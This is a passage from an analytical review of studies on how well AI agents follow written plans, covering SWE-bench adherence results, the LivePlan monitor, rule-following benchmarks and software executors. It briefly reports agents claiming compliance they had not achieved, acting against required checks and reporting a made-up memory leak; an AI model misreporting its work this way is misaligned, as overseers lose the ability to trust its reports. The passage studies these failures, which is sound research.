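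### What the models did with the standard plan

The table gives results on the main benchmark. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the average for bugs the agent fixed and the second is for bugs it didn't fix.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
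| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 |

Devstral-small went through nearly every phase in order. The other three models left out about a quarter of the plan on average, and they tended to skip reproducing the bug. When the DeepSeek models did reproduce it, they often did so before navigating. DeepSeek-V3 almost never went outside the plan, while Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini frequently ran the project's existing tests as well.

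Adherence was slightly higher in successful runs than in failed ones for three of the models. The difference was statistically significant for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), but not for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini's adherence was slightly higher in failed runs, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.285).

GPT-5 mini seems to follow the plan more closely on harder bugs. On easy ones, where the bug report often contains enough information to locate the fault, it tends to go straight from navigation to the patch. If that is right, adherence is partly a sign that an agent is having trouble, which would explain why failed runs score higher on adherence. The breakdown by difficulty is broadly consistent with this. GPT-5 mini's adherence on easy bugs was 0.75 when it succeeded and 0.81 when it failed, but on hard bugs it was 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68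 when it failed. The hard group is small, so the reversal may not mean much.

These comparisons can't establish that following the plan causes success, because a bug's difficulty could affect both. The settings with altered plans are better evidence, since the same agent works on the same bugs and only the plan changes.

### Without a plan

All four models fixed fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the system prompt. The drop was small for Devstral-small, which still went through the plan's four phases mostly in order, and for GPT-5 mini, which followed a version of the plan that often left out reproducing the bug. The drop was much larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1. These models mostly just navigated the code and wrote a patch.

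Overall, DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan less closely than any other model, yet its success fell the most without it. So a plan can help an agent that doesn't follow it properly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan keeps the model's step-by-step reasoning focused, and that without it the DeepSeek models settle on an answer too soon. For anyone deciding whether to write a plan, the effect on success matters more than the adherence score.

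Across the four models, there were 96 cases in which a model failed to fix a bug with the plan but fixed it without the plan. Many of these cases were due to chance, because an agent's result on the same bug varies from run to run. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard setting three times and kept only the bugs on which a model always succeeded or always failed. That left 31 of the 96 cases, 16 of them from Devstral-small.

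In those cases the reproduction phase was usually the problem. Writing a test that reproduces a bug is hard, and the models sometimes wrote a wrong one. They then patched the code, failed their own test, patched again and never recovered. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. Requiring a step that an agent does badly can therefore make its results worse, and a research agent could get stuck in the same way on a faulty baseline.

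Liu and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model remembered the patch from its training data. In that case, the plan made the agent try to work out the repair itself, which it couldn't do. On the benchmark, this counts as harm from the plan, but someone who wants the agent to work on new bugs might disagree.

### Incomplete, longer and reordered plans

Deleting one phase often did more damage than deleting the whole plan. The table summarises the effect on the number of bugs fixed, relative to the standard plan:

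| Change | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Small drop | Small drop | Large drop | Largest drop |
| No reproduction phase | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop | Severe drop |
| No validation phase | Milder than without reproduction | Large drop | Slight drop | Severe drop |
| Existing tests added at start and end | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop | Severe drop |
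| Plan repeated every five steps | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |

An incomplete plan can be worse than no plan, probably because a model treats the plan as complete. With no plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini followed habits that include most of the right phases. When the plan left out only reproduction, they reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, so the omission apparently worked as a weak instruction to skip that step. Leaving out validation hurt GPT-5 mini most, which normally uses that phase to detect and improve wrong patches.

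Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none. The results for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fit that conclusion well, but DeepSeek-V3 looks like an exception. It did much worse without a plan, but only slightly worse with a plan that left out the validation phase, which it tends to skip anyway unless asked. An incomplete plan probably does the most harm when it omits a step the agent would otherwise have taken.

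DeepSeek-R1's results under altered plans are hard to interpret because the model often stopped writing tool calls in the format that SWE-agent can run and wrote them as ordinary text instead. SWE-agent returned an error, the model repeated the mistake, and eventually SWE-agent ended the run. This happened on 349 of the 500 bugs when the plan left out the reproduction step. The errors also occurred when the plan left out the validation step or included the project's existing tests.

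This is the study's closest link between planning and tool errors, but it's a strange one because the deleted phase concerned how to repair software, not how to write a tool call. Liu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded short-term results too heavily, but they didn't test this. The effect could also be specific to one model with one set of prompts. Whatever the cause, part of the apparent harm from bad plans comes from agents that could no longer act. In the setting without validation, DeepSeek-R1's failed runs covered only 20 percent of the planned phases on average, and most of its runs ended early because of the tool-call errors.

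Rejecting DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls didn't help, and it kept making the same error until the run ended. Anyone who changes an agent's plan should therefore check that the agent's tool calls still work before judging the plan.

Adding good advice to the plan didn't reliably help either. Developers commonly run a project's existing tests before and after a change to check whether they broke anything, so Liu and colleagues added those steps. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did this and barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 got worse and often failed to incorporate the new phases. Running a large test suite at the start produces pages of output, and the agent focused on setting up the test environment instead of looking for the bug. Asking for a summary of the changes after the repair made little difference to most models.

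When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Its success rate and GPT-5 mini's both fell moderately. DeepSeek-V3 complied more readily and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but its success rate on bugs with stable outcomes went from 38.3 to 38 percent, so there was probably no real gain. Liu and colleagues describe agents that kept to their own order as choosing effective workflows over the prescribed one. But habit would produce the same behaviour, and the traces don't show which explanation is right.

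### Do reminders help?

Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps to test whether agents were losing track of it as the context grew. All four models fixed more bugs with these reminders, and the improvement held on the bugs with stable outcomes. According to the study, the reminders brought agents back from side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories.

Adherence rose only for DeepSeek-V3, though, and stayed about the same for the other three models. So the reminders probably helped by refocusing the agent on the bug rather than by making it carry out more of the planned phases. A reminder of the goal alone might have worked as well. *Drift No More?* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that models' departure from the intended behaviour levelled off over many turns of conversation, and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

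Timing and content matter too. Several of the same researchers built LivePlan, a system that watches an agent for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or an attempt to submit an unvalidated patch, and then gives it advice about the next step. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, compared this with advice every five steps and with SAGE, which studies a finished run, writes a new plan and starts again. The table gives the share of bugs fixed on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark:

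| Model | Standard plan only | New plan from SAGE | Advice every five steps | Advice when trouble appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The advice came from a stronger model than the one doing the work, so some of the gain reflects the stronger model's ability. The advice also differed from the plain reminders in the earlier study. Chance also inflates the differences. On bugs where the agent had the same result in two ordinary runs, LivePlan's gain over the standard plan fell from 12.3 to 7.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and from 15.2 to 9.9 for Gemini. Gemini's advantage from better timing almost disappeared, at 18.8 percent compared with 18.3 percent for advice every five steps.

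A better reason to limit advice is that unnecessary advice can make an otherwise successful run fail. Advice every five steps turned 11 to 17 successes per model into failures, while LivePlan turned two, two and seven. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 had the exact location of the bug on screen at step 10, but the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it yet and recommended more exploration. By the time the advisor suggested a patch, at step 15, the agent had already decided to stop.

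SAGE's results are further evidence that a confident, wrong plan can do harm. SAGE lowered success for two of the three models. In one case, the new plan was to edit a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch, though it had fixed the same bug in its original run. The plans were often very specific, down to line numbers, and the weaker models had trouble telling when the details were wrong. This is a particular worry for fixed research plans, because the person or model writing them can't know everything the data will contain.

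### Why agents leave the plan

Liu and colleagues offer several explanations, partly as conjecture, for the deviations in their main study. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported explanation is that training gives each model its own way of working, which competes with the written plan. Models with no plan still followed recognisable routines, and the phases they skipped under the standard plan were often missing from those routines. An agent can therefore score well just because the plan happens to match its routine. When the plan dropped reproduction, GPT-5 mini's coverage rose from roughly 0.74 to 0.95, largely because the plan no longer included a phase that the model often skips.

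*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 newer models follow rules because they are told to or because they would have acted that way anyway. The researchers wrote rules for coding agents and, where they could, ran the tasks without a rule to find out what agents do by default. They labelled the remaining rules by judgement. Over 2,160 runs, every model followed rules that went against its defaults less often than rules in general. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12, followed 85.9 percent of all rules and 78.6 percent of those that went against default behaviour.

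On average, the models' compliance with rules that oppose their defaults was 5.8 percentage points below their overall compliance. This understates the effect because the overall figure includes those rules. They make up about half of the verdicts, so the gap between them and all the other rules is roughly 12 points. Defaults clearly matter, although the models still followed about 72 percent of the rules that opposed them. A language model helped decide 86.8 percent of the verdicts, so the exact rates depend on its judgement.

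In a smaller test with conflicting instructions, agents gave more weight to those in system prompts, project files and user requests than to those in tool and skill descriptions. A developer who relies on a written plan should probably not put it in a tool description.

The idea that agents lose track of the plan as the context grows has weaker support. The reminder experiment is consistent with it, but reminders could also help in a short context, and Liu and colleagues didn't vary context length separately. Devstral-small followed the plan most closely, although its traces were by far the most complex, averaging 86 distinct actions compared with 15 for DeepSeek-V3. This doesn't refute the idea, because longer runs also give an agent more chances to cover every phase. Across the models, adherence barely correlated with trace size (at most 0.2).

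Contamination, where a model has seen the benchmark's bugs or their solutions in training, is even harder to assess. A model trained on successful repairs of the same bugs might appear to follow the plan when it is only repeating a familiar sequence. To test this, Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro, whose makers chose projects with licences that make them less likely to appear in training data. Average adherence fell by 13 percent. Agents spent most of their effort alternating between navigation and patching, and many never reached validation.

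The fall in adherence could mean that agents followed the plan on the familiar benchmark partly from memory. It could also mean that agents stray from the plan on harder tasks, since SWE-bench Pro is harder as well as less contaminated. The sample was also small, because the models could solve so few of the 266 Python tasks that Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model had fixed under the standard plan. A cleaner test would use new bugs that are as hard as those in the familiar benchmark. Either explanation is discouraging for research agents, since research tasks are both unfamiliar and hard.

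If habit is the main cause, training should help more than better wording. Liu and colleagues call for training models to follow whatever plan they receive, instead of building one workflow into them. *OPRD* (2026) describes a method that partly does this. During training, a teacher model is given reminders about the task's constraints and about specific mistakes, and a student model that doesn't get the reminders learns to behave like the teacher. The method treats the two kinds of reminder differently because a limit on which files the agent may change applies throughout the run, while a reminder about a failed test is useful at one decision and could be misleading later.

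### Newer models

The four models in *From Plan to Action* date from 2025 or earlier, and two of them are small. Some of their deviations have already become rare. LivePlan checked for a narrower set of plan violations: patching before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, and submitting without validation. On SWE-bench Pro, it detected at least one in 80.7 percent of DeepSeek-V3's runs, 43.9 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 1.9 percent of MiniMax-M2.5's. MiniMax-M2.5 is built for coding agents, and a four-phase repair plan is probably close to what it learned in training.

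Much stronger models still have difficulty with long and unfamiliar instructions. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. It changed the rules in each handbook, such as who may approve a payment, so that agents couldn't rely on what they had learned elsewhere. Ordinary software checked the results, including whether the agent had done anything forbidden. In one task, the agent had to schedule three exit interviews, and it passed only if the final calendar contained exactly the original 283 events plus those three.

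Claude Fable 5 did best among 30 model configurations, meeting every requirement in 36.2 percent of its attempts. Most of the leading configurations stayed below 25 percent. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leaders' scores, so the agents often did most of the job correctly. These figures aren't comparable with the adherence scores above, because meeting every requirement is a strict standard and a handbook contains far more rules than a four-phase plan. Reliability now seems to depend a lot on how long and unusual the instructions are.

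More written guidance doesn't necessarily improve an agent's work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested files that tell coding agents about a project and how to work in it, and found no improvement in task success across several agents and models. These files contain general guidance as well as procedures, so the result is only indirect evidence about plans.

The failures in *HANDBOOK.md* resemble those in research projects. Agents lost the details of rules during long runs, and some ran a required check and then acted against its result. A score for phase coverage would count that check as done. Agents also reported complying when they hadn't, so an agent's own report is poor evidence that it followed the plan.

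## Does it help to have software execute the plan?

If an agent doesn't reliably follow a plan in its instructions, a developer can have ordinary software control the order of the steps. The evidence for doing this with a fixed plan is mixed. In the most direct test, software running a fixed plan did better than an agent with no plan in seven of twelve comparisons and worse in five. Programs that let the agent subdivide its plan or try several plans beat the agent with no plan more often.

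Oota and colleagues ran this test with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. In the first condition, the agent worked in an ordinary ReAct loop without a plan. In the second, the model wrote a plan, which the agent received as text in the same loop. In the third, a program designed for that type of plan controlled the order of work. All three conditions used the same tools and the same limit of 24 actions, and each ran with three random seeds.

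None of the four benchmarks involves research:

- **ALFWorld** has 134 household tasks in a text simulation, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. The agent has to find the objects first.
- **Mind2Web** has 1,341 tasks that take several steps on a website.
- **WebArena** contributes 204 tasks on sites such as shops, forums and code repositories.
- **SWE-bench Verified** has the same 500 software repairs that Liu and colleagues used, but here the agents couldn't run any tests. They could neither reproduce a bug nor validate a patch.

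### How often agents keep to their own plans

Oota and colleagues first measured how often an agent with a plan in its context carried out the planned steps in order. Their software matches each step to an action in the trace, ignoring extra actions in between, and fails the run if any step is missing or out of order. In one ALFWorld run, the plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit two countertops to find the mug, but it did everything else in order, so the run passed.

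| Runs that kept the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma 4's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench.

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full. On ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this drop is expected because a longer plan has more steps to miss. An agent that carries out each step in its place 80 percent of the time would follow 33 percent of five-step plans and 13 percent of nine-step plans. The drop on ALFWorld is steeper, perhaps because agents with long plans ran out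 of actions.

These percentages are rough because it's often unclear whether a run followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Its judgments are therefore no worse than a person's, but neither are very reliable. This is a good argument for formal plans, since a plan in ordinary English often doesn't specify what counts as carrying it out.

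### Four kinds of executor

In the third condition, one of four programs ran the plan:

- **Predefined (fixed):** the model writes a complete plan, and the program hands over the steps one at a time.
- **Sequential:** the program also hands over one step at a time, but after each result the model can rewrite the remaining steps.
- **Hierarchical:** the model divides the task into subgoals and those into smaller steps, which separate model calls then carry out. On SWE-bench, the model works out the details of a phase only when it gets there, so the plan isn't complete in advance.
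- **Search:** the model writes up to four competing plans and tries each one from a fresh start. A language model then picks the best attempt using a list of criteria, without knowing which attempts succeeded.

Oota and colleagues ran every task with every executor, regardless of which type of plan the model would have chosen. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over seeds.

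| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined (fixed) | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
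| Mind2Web, Gemma 4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

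### Fixed plans compared with no plan

The fixed plan did better than having no plan in seven of the twelve rows. The sequential executor did so in eight, and the hierarchical and search executors in ten each. Giving the agent its plan only as text helped in six. Some of these differences are too small to matter, such as the fixed plan's 1.2-point loss for DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench, which is smaller than the variation between seeds.

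The effect depends heavily on the model. Gemma 4 gained the most from a fixed plan. Its success rate rose from 11.2 to 51.5 percent on ALFWorld, nearly tripled on Mind2Web and nearly doubled on SWE-bench. DeepSeek-V4 was the best model without a plan on Mind2Web, SWE-bench and WebArena, and it did worse with a fixed plan on all three. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that fixed plans mainly help agents that organise their own work badly.

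All four executors raised Gemma 4's success on ALFWorld to between 49.5 and 60.0 percent, so the gain may have little to do with the plan being fixed. It more likely comes from something the executors share, such as giving the model one small piece of work at a time.

Comparing the predefined and sequential executors comes closest to isolating the effect of fixing the plan. Both give the agent one step at a time, but only the sequential executor allows the plan to change. The fixed plan did better in five rows and the revisable plan in seven. The revisable plan did better in all three rows on ALFWorld, where a plan made in advance is written before the agent knows where objects such as a mug are. But replanning doesn't always help, since the fixed plan did better for Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 on both Mind2Web and SWE-bench.

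*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that write a full plan first with agents that choose one step at a time, on questions that require combining several facts from a knowledge base or from documents. Planning in full was about as accurate and used between a third and half as many tokens, which can save money. The agents that planned in full could replan when they needed to, so the result supports writing a complete plan first but not keeping it fixed.

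### Why success on ALFWorld rose from 48 to 92 percent

Oota and colleagues highlight a much larger gain in their abstract. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48 percent with its plan as text to 92 percent with a matching executor. But that executor was search, which is nearly the opposite of a fixed plan. With the fixed plan, the model reached only 55.6 percent.

Search also makes several attempts at each task, averaging 3.3 for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld. To see how much this matters, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same kind of judge pick one attempt. Success rose from 44.0 to 52.6 percent, and reached only 60.0 percent when a task counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. Extra attempts therefore explain a minority of the gain on ALFWorld. They explain more on SWE-bench, where three runs without a plan and a judge did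 slightly better than search for both models tested.

Search probably does so well on ALFWorld because the competing plans cover different possibilities. The instructions for writing them suggest varying the guess about where an object is. If one plan sends the agent to the fridge for a tomato and another sends it to the countertop, one of them is likely to be right. With a single fixed plan, the agent has to rely on one guess.

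The hierarchical executor is better evidence that software control helps, since it reached 84.0 percent for DeepSeek-V4 without trying competing plans. Oota and colleagues are probably wrong that three tries with this executor reach 96.3 percent, which would beat search. Their table lists that number for two tries with search. For Gemma 4, the table shows that three tries with the hierarchical executor solve 81.3 percent of tasks, compared with 49.5 percent for search. But the 81.3 percent figure counts a task as solved if any try succeeds, whereas search has to pick one attempt without knowing the result.

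The hierarchical and search executors generally used more tokens and model calls than the others. This doesn't fully explain the difference between their results, because search solved more tasks than the hierarchical executor on ALFWorld with fewer tokens, for both DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6. Their advantage over a ReAct loop was largest on long tasks, which is encouraging for research agents. But both executors leave decisions open, so their advantage doesn't show that a fixed plan helps.

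### How much the executor enforces

The predefined executor controls which step the model receives next, but it doesn't force the model to follow that step. On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the prompt describes each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and instructs the model to ignore the step if the task needs something else. SOTERIA's strict mode, in contrast, blocks any call that the plan doesn't allow.

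Oota and colleagues don't run their order check on the executors, because the program hands over the steps in order by design. The executors' perfect record therefore describes only what the agent was asked to do. Comparing it with the 12 to 68 percent of text plans that agents followed is misleading, because that figure describes what the agents did.

The results are less favorable on a separate measure of how many planned steps the agent finished. With a fixed plan, agents completed every step in 54 to 73 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 3 to 9 percent of Mind2Web tasks. On SWE-bench, tested with two models and a single seed, they completed every step in 1 percent of tasks. DeepSeek-V4 finished an average of 1.4 of its 4.8 planned steps on SWE-bench but still fixed about 37 percent of the bugs.

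Almost all of those repairs therefore came from runs that didn't complete the plan. The prompt tells the agent to put the repair ahead of the step, so it can make the whole repair during an early step. As with DeepSeek-R1 in Liu and colleagues' study, an agent may benefit from a plan without following all of it. Leaving the plan unfinished is fine in software repair, because tests of the final code decide whether the agent succeeded. In a research project, the unfinished steps might include the baseline or the second and third seeds, and a result without them could look just as convincing.

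### Good-looking plans and good choices of plan

A plan that looks good isn't much more likely to succeed. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3, using only the goal, the tools and the plan itself. Across individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.18 and was sometimes slightly negative. Qwen3.6's search plans had the lowest average rating, at 1.94, but the highest success rate. Most other types of plan averaged above 2.5, and ratings that vary so little make a correlation harder to detect. Still, a person's approval of a research plan because it reads well probably doesn't predict much about the outcome.

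Models were also bad at choosing the right executor for a task. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, letting the model choose gave worse results than using the single best executor for every task. Oota and colleagues also shuffled each model's choices randomly among the tasks. In the ten combinations they tested this way, the real choices didn't beat the shuffled ones by more than chance could explain. Letting the model reason before choosing didn't reliably help, but showing it examples of tasks and the executors that solved them often did. For now, a developer would do better to try the executors on a sample of tasks and keep the best one.

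### A procedure written by an expert

In Oota and colleagues' study, the model wrote the plan for each task. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), experts instead wrote a general procedure as a program, called a blueprint. The program determines the next step and calls a language model only for limited jobs within a step, such as interpreting an error log.

One of their examples is a Java program that has run out of memory. An engineer would first check how the program is reclaiming memory, then, if one region is full, save a snapshot of the memory and search it for the leak. A blueprint puts these steps and conditions into code, so the model can't skip the snapshot, though it can still misread the evidence. Each step can also have a tool contract, so that execution stops at that step if the snapshot contains nothing useful.

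Qiu and colleagues tested this approach on TravelPlanner, the benchmark of multi-day trips. The blueprint produced a fully valid trip for 35.56 percent of requests, compared with 18.00 percent for an earlier system that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. They also report that violations of the benchmark's rules fell from 275 to 11, but both comparisons overstate the improvement.

The earlier system comes from *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). It scored 18.00 percent on the benchmark's test set of 1,000 requests, but 23.33 percent on the validation set of 180. The blueprint's 35.56 percent is 64 out of 180, and no whole number of requests out of 1,000 gives that percentage. Qiu and colleagues therefore probably compared their own system's validation score with ATLAS's test score. On the same 180 requests, the gain would be about 12 percentage points instead of 17.6, which is still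 substantial.

The count of 11 violations covers only the benchmark's commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant. But only 54.44 percent of the blueprint's 180 trips passed all of those rules, so 82 trips must have broken at least one. The two numbers can't both be right unless the count leaves out many violations.

Violations of the other kind of rule, which covers requirements such as the traveller's budget, rose from 265 to 336. One explanation is that commonsense rules are the same for every trip, so an expert can write them into the program once. A traveller's own requirements differ, and the program still has to extract them from each request. If so, fixed code would help most with the parts of a task that never change.

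### Enforcement or expert knowledge?

Even a fair comparison with ATLAS wouldn't isolate the effect of having software run the plan. In ATLAS, language models have to work out the rules themselves, whereas the blueprint's programmer can put them into the code. The blueprint could therefore perform better because its rules are better, because software enforces them, or both.

Qiu and colleagues try to separate these explanations by giving other agents the same rules as text. The blueprint scored 37.2 and the agents with written rules scored 24.5, a difference Qiu and colleagues attribute to enforcement. This is the right experiment, but the scores don't fit the measure the table is supposed to report, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

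An earlier version of the paper has a similar problem. It tests the approach on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of an airline and a shop under written policies. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the complete system solved 77.0 percent of shop tasks and 56.0 percent of airline tasks, compared with 69.2 and 46.0 percent for an ordinary tool-calling agent. The paper then adds the system's parts one at a time:

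| Version | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling agent | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| Add the coded workflow | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| Add a step that checks proposed actions against the rules | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Complete system | 77.0% | 56.0% |

The coded workflow seems to add almost nothing and the rule check about 10 to 14 points, but the table's rows aren't directly comparable. Qiu and colleagues state that every row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the first row matches their result for GPT-4o exactly, and the second matches their result for the older Claude 3 Sonnet. The jump at the third row could therefore come from a better model rather than the rule check.

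The complete system also had better tools for the shop tasks, including one that could process a return in a single call instead of several. In one selected task, this cut tool calls from eleven to two. A developer can give an agent better tools without fixing its plan, so any gain from them shouldn't count as evidence for software control.

The most informative evidence comes from a small test by Qiu and colleagues on two systems they used at work, one for investigating memory failures and one for investigating crashes in mobile apps. They removed individual checks but kept the steps in the same order. Without one check, the first system analysed an empty result and reported a made-up memory leak. Without another, the second system tried to work on a file that didn't exist. An agent with no fixed procedure had produced the same kind of confident error.

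These examples don't establish an error rate, but they show that an agent can complete every step in order and still hallucinate. The checks on each step's results caught the errors. Qiu and colleagues accept that the fixed structure "does not make the model more accurate; it makes failures debuggable", because an engineer can see which step failed. Their figures from regular use fit this account. Unsafe actions in the memory system fell from six per quarter to none, and false alarms in the crash system fell from 30 to 8 percent. Neither figure comes from a controlled experiment, and people reviewed every draft before acting on it.

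ATLAS itself offers some evidence for leaving the procedure more open. It lets the agent search again when it can't build a valid trip from what it has found. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, searching once and then planning succeeded on 20.6 percent of the validation requests. Adding up to three rounds of checking and revision raised this to 31.1 percent, and allowing further searches raised it to 44.4 percent. Repeated checking had stopped helping because the missing hotel or flight wasn't in the agent's data. The 44.4 percent is higher than the blueprint's score, though it was achieved with a different model.

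### Who writes the plan

The model can easily write a new plan for each task, but it has to write a fixed plan before it has seen the data, the code or the location of the mug. An expert's procedure can include what people have learned from many earlier cases, which is probably a large part of its advantage. Writing one is worth the effort only if the same kind of task comes up repeatedly.

The programs are short. Qiu and colleagues' blueprint for handling leave requests has 87 lines of code, the one for mobile crashes has 290 and the one for memory failures has 332. People wrote such procedures with an AI assistant, and more than 90 percent of 53 workflows passed within five rounds of discussion. To pass, a program had to run, meet its conditions on a simple test task and satisfy a reviewer, which is much easier than working reliably. Some of the others were hard to finish because the business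 rules contradicted each other, and someone had to resolve the contradiction before any program could follow them.

This approach only partly suits research. The main idea of an experiment is usually new, so no expert has a tested procedure for it. Qiu and colleagues themselves recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems. But much of the surrounding work is the same across experiments. For the small experiment with two models, a laboratory could write one program that keeps the held-out data away from training, runs both models with the same three seeds and calculates the difference. The agent would write only the modified training code.

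That division would prevent several errors in Trehan and Chopra's projects, such as running a single seed, but not the central error in WM-1, because the training script could still contain the wrong algorithm.

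## What happens when results contradict a fixed plan?

The main objection to fixed plans is that researchers have to write them before they know the results. Such a plan rests on guesses about the data, the code and the hypothesis, and one of those guesses may prove wrong within a few steps.

In the small experiment that compares a baseline with a modified model, the state-machine version of the plan would stop if the dataset had 6,000 records instead of the planned 10,000. But if all three baseline runs finished and the baseline had learned nothing and was only guessing, the plan would continue, because its guard only counts finished runs.

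### Four responses

The agent can stop, follow the plan regardless, improvise, or amend the plan on the record.

| Response | Only 6,000 records | Baseline only guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No conclusion, but no false one | No conclusion, but no false one |
| Follow the plan regardless | Fair comparison, but for models trained on less data | Meaningless "improvement" over a broken baseline |
| Improvise | Possibly a mix of data from different sources, with no mention of it | Possibly a good repair, possibly a baseline that is easy to beat |
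| Amend on the record | Same comparison, and readers know its limits | Repaired baseline, and readers can check the repair |

Following the plan does little harm when records are missing, unless the missing records are all of one kind. But following the plan when the baseline only guesses ruins the experiment. Something similar happened in the WM-2 project, where the baseline received zeros instead of rewards.

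Improvising can save an experiment, but it also gives luck more chances. Suppose the modification does nothing, and each version of the comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a convincing gain anyway. If an agent tries ten independent versions and reports the best, its chance of a false success is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Versions that share data aren't independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but it is still well above 5 percent.

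An amendment avoids this only if the agent makes it before the scoring step. Both surprises here occur before then, so an agent that obeys the held-out rule can't choose its change to suit the final scores. If it amends the plan after scoring, the new result is only a hypothesis, and the agent needs fresh data to test it.

### Broken tools and impossible tasks

Each of these responses requires the agent to notice the problem. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 12 models and 4,209 planning problems, taken from general tool-use benchmarks and an online agent platform, not from research. In some problems, the model writes a whole plan before acting. In others, it sees a partly finished run, including the tools' results, and predicts the next one to three actions. A language model judges the answers.

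Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones reduced accuracy more for whole plans than for next-step decisions in 10 of the 12 models. GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3 to 55.4 percent, while its share of correct next steps fell from 85.3 to 78.7 percent. Some of this difference is unavoidable because a whole plan involves more tool choices. The difference still matters for fixed plans because an agent that can't revise its plan can't correct a wrong choice.

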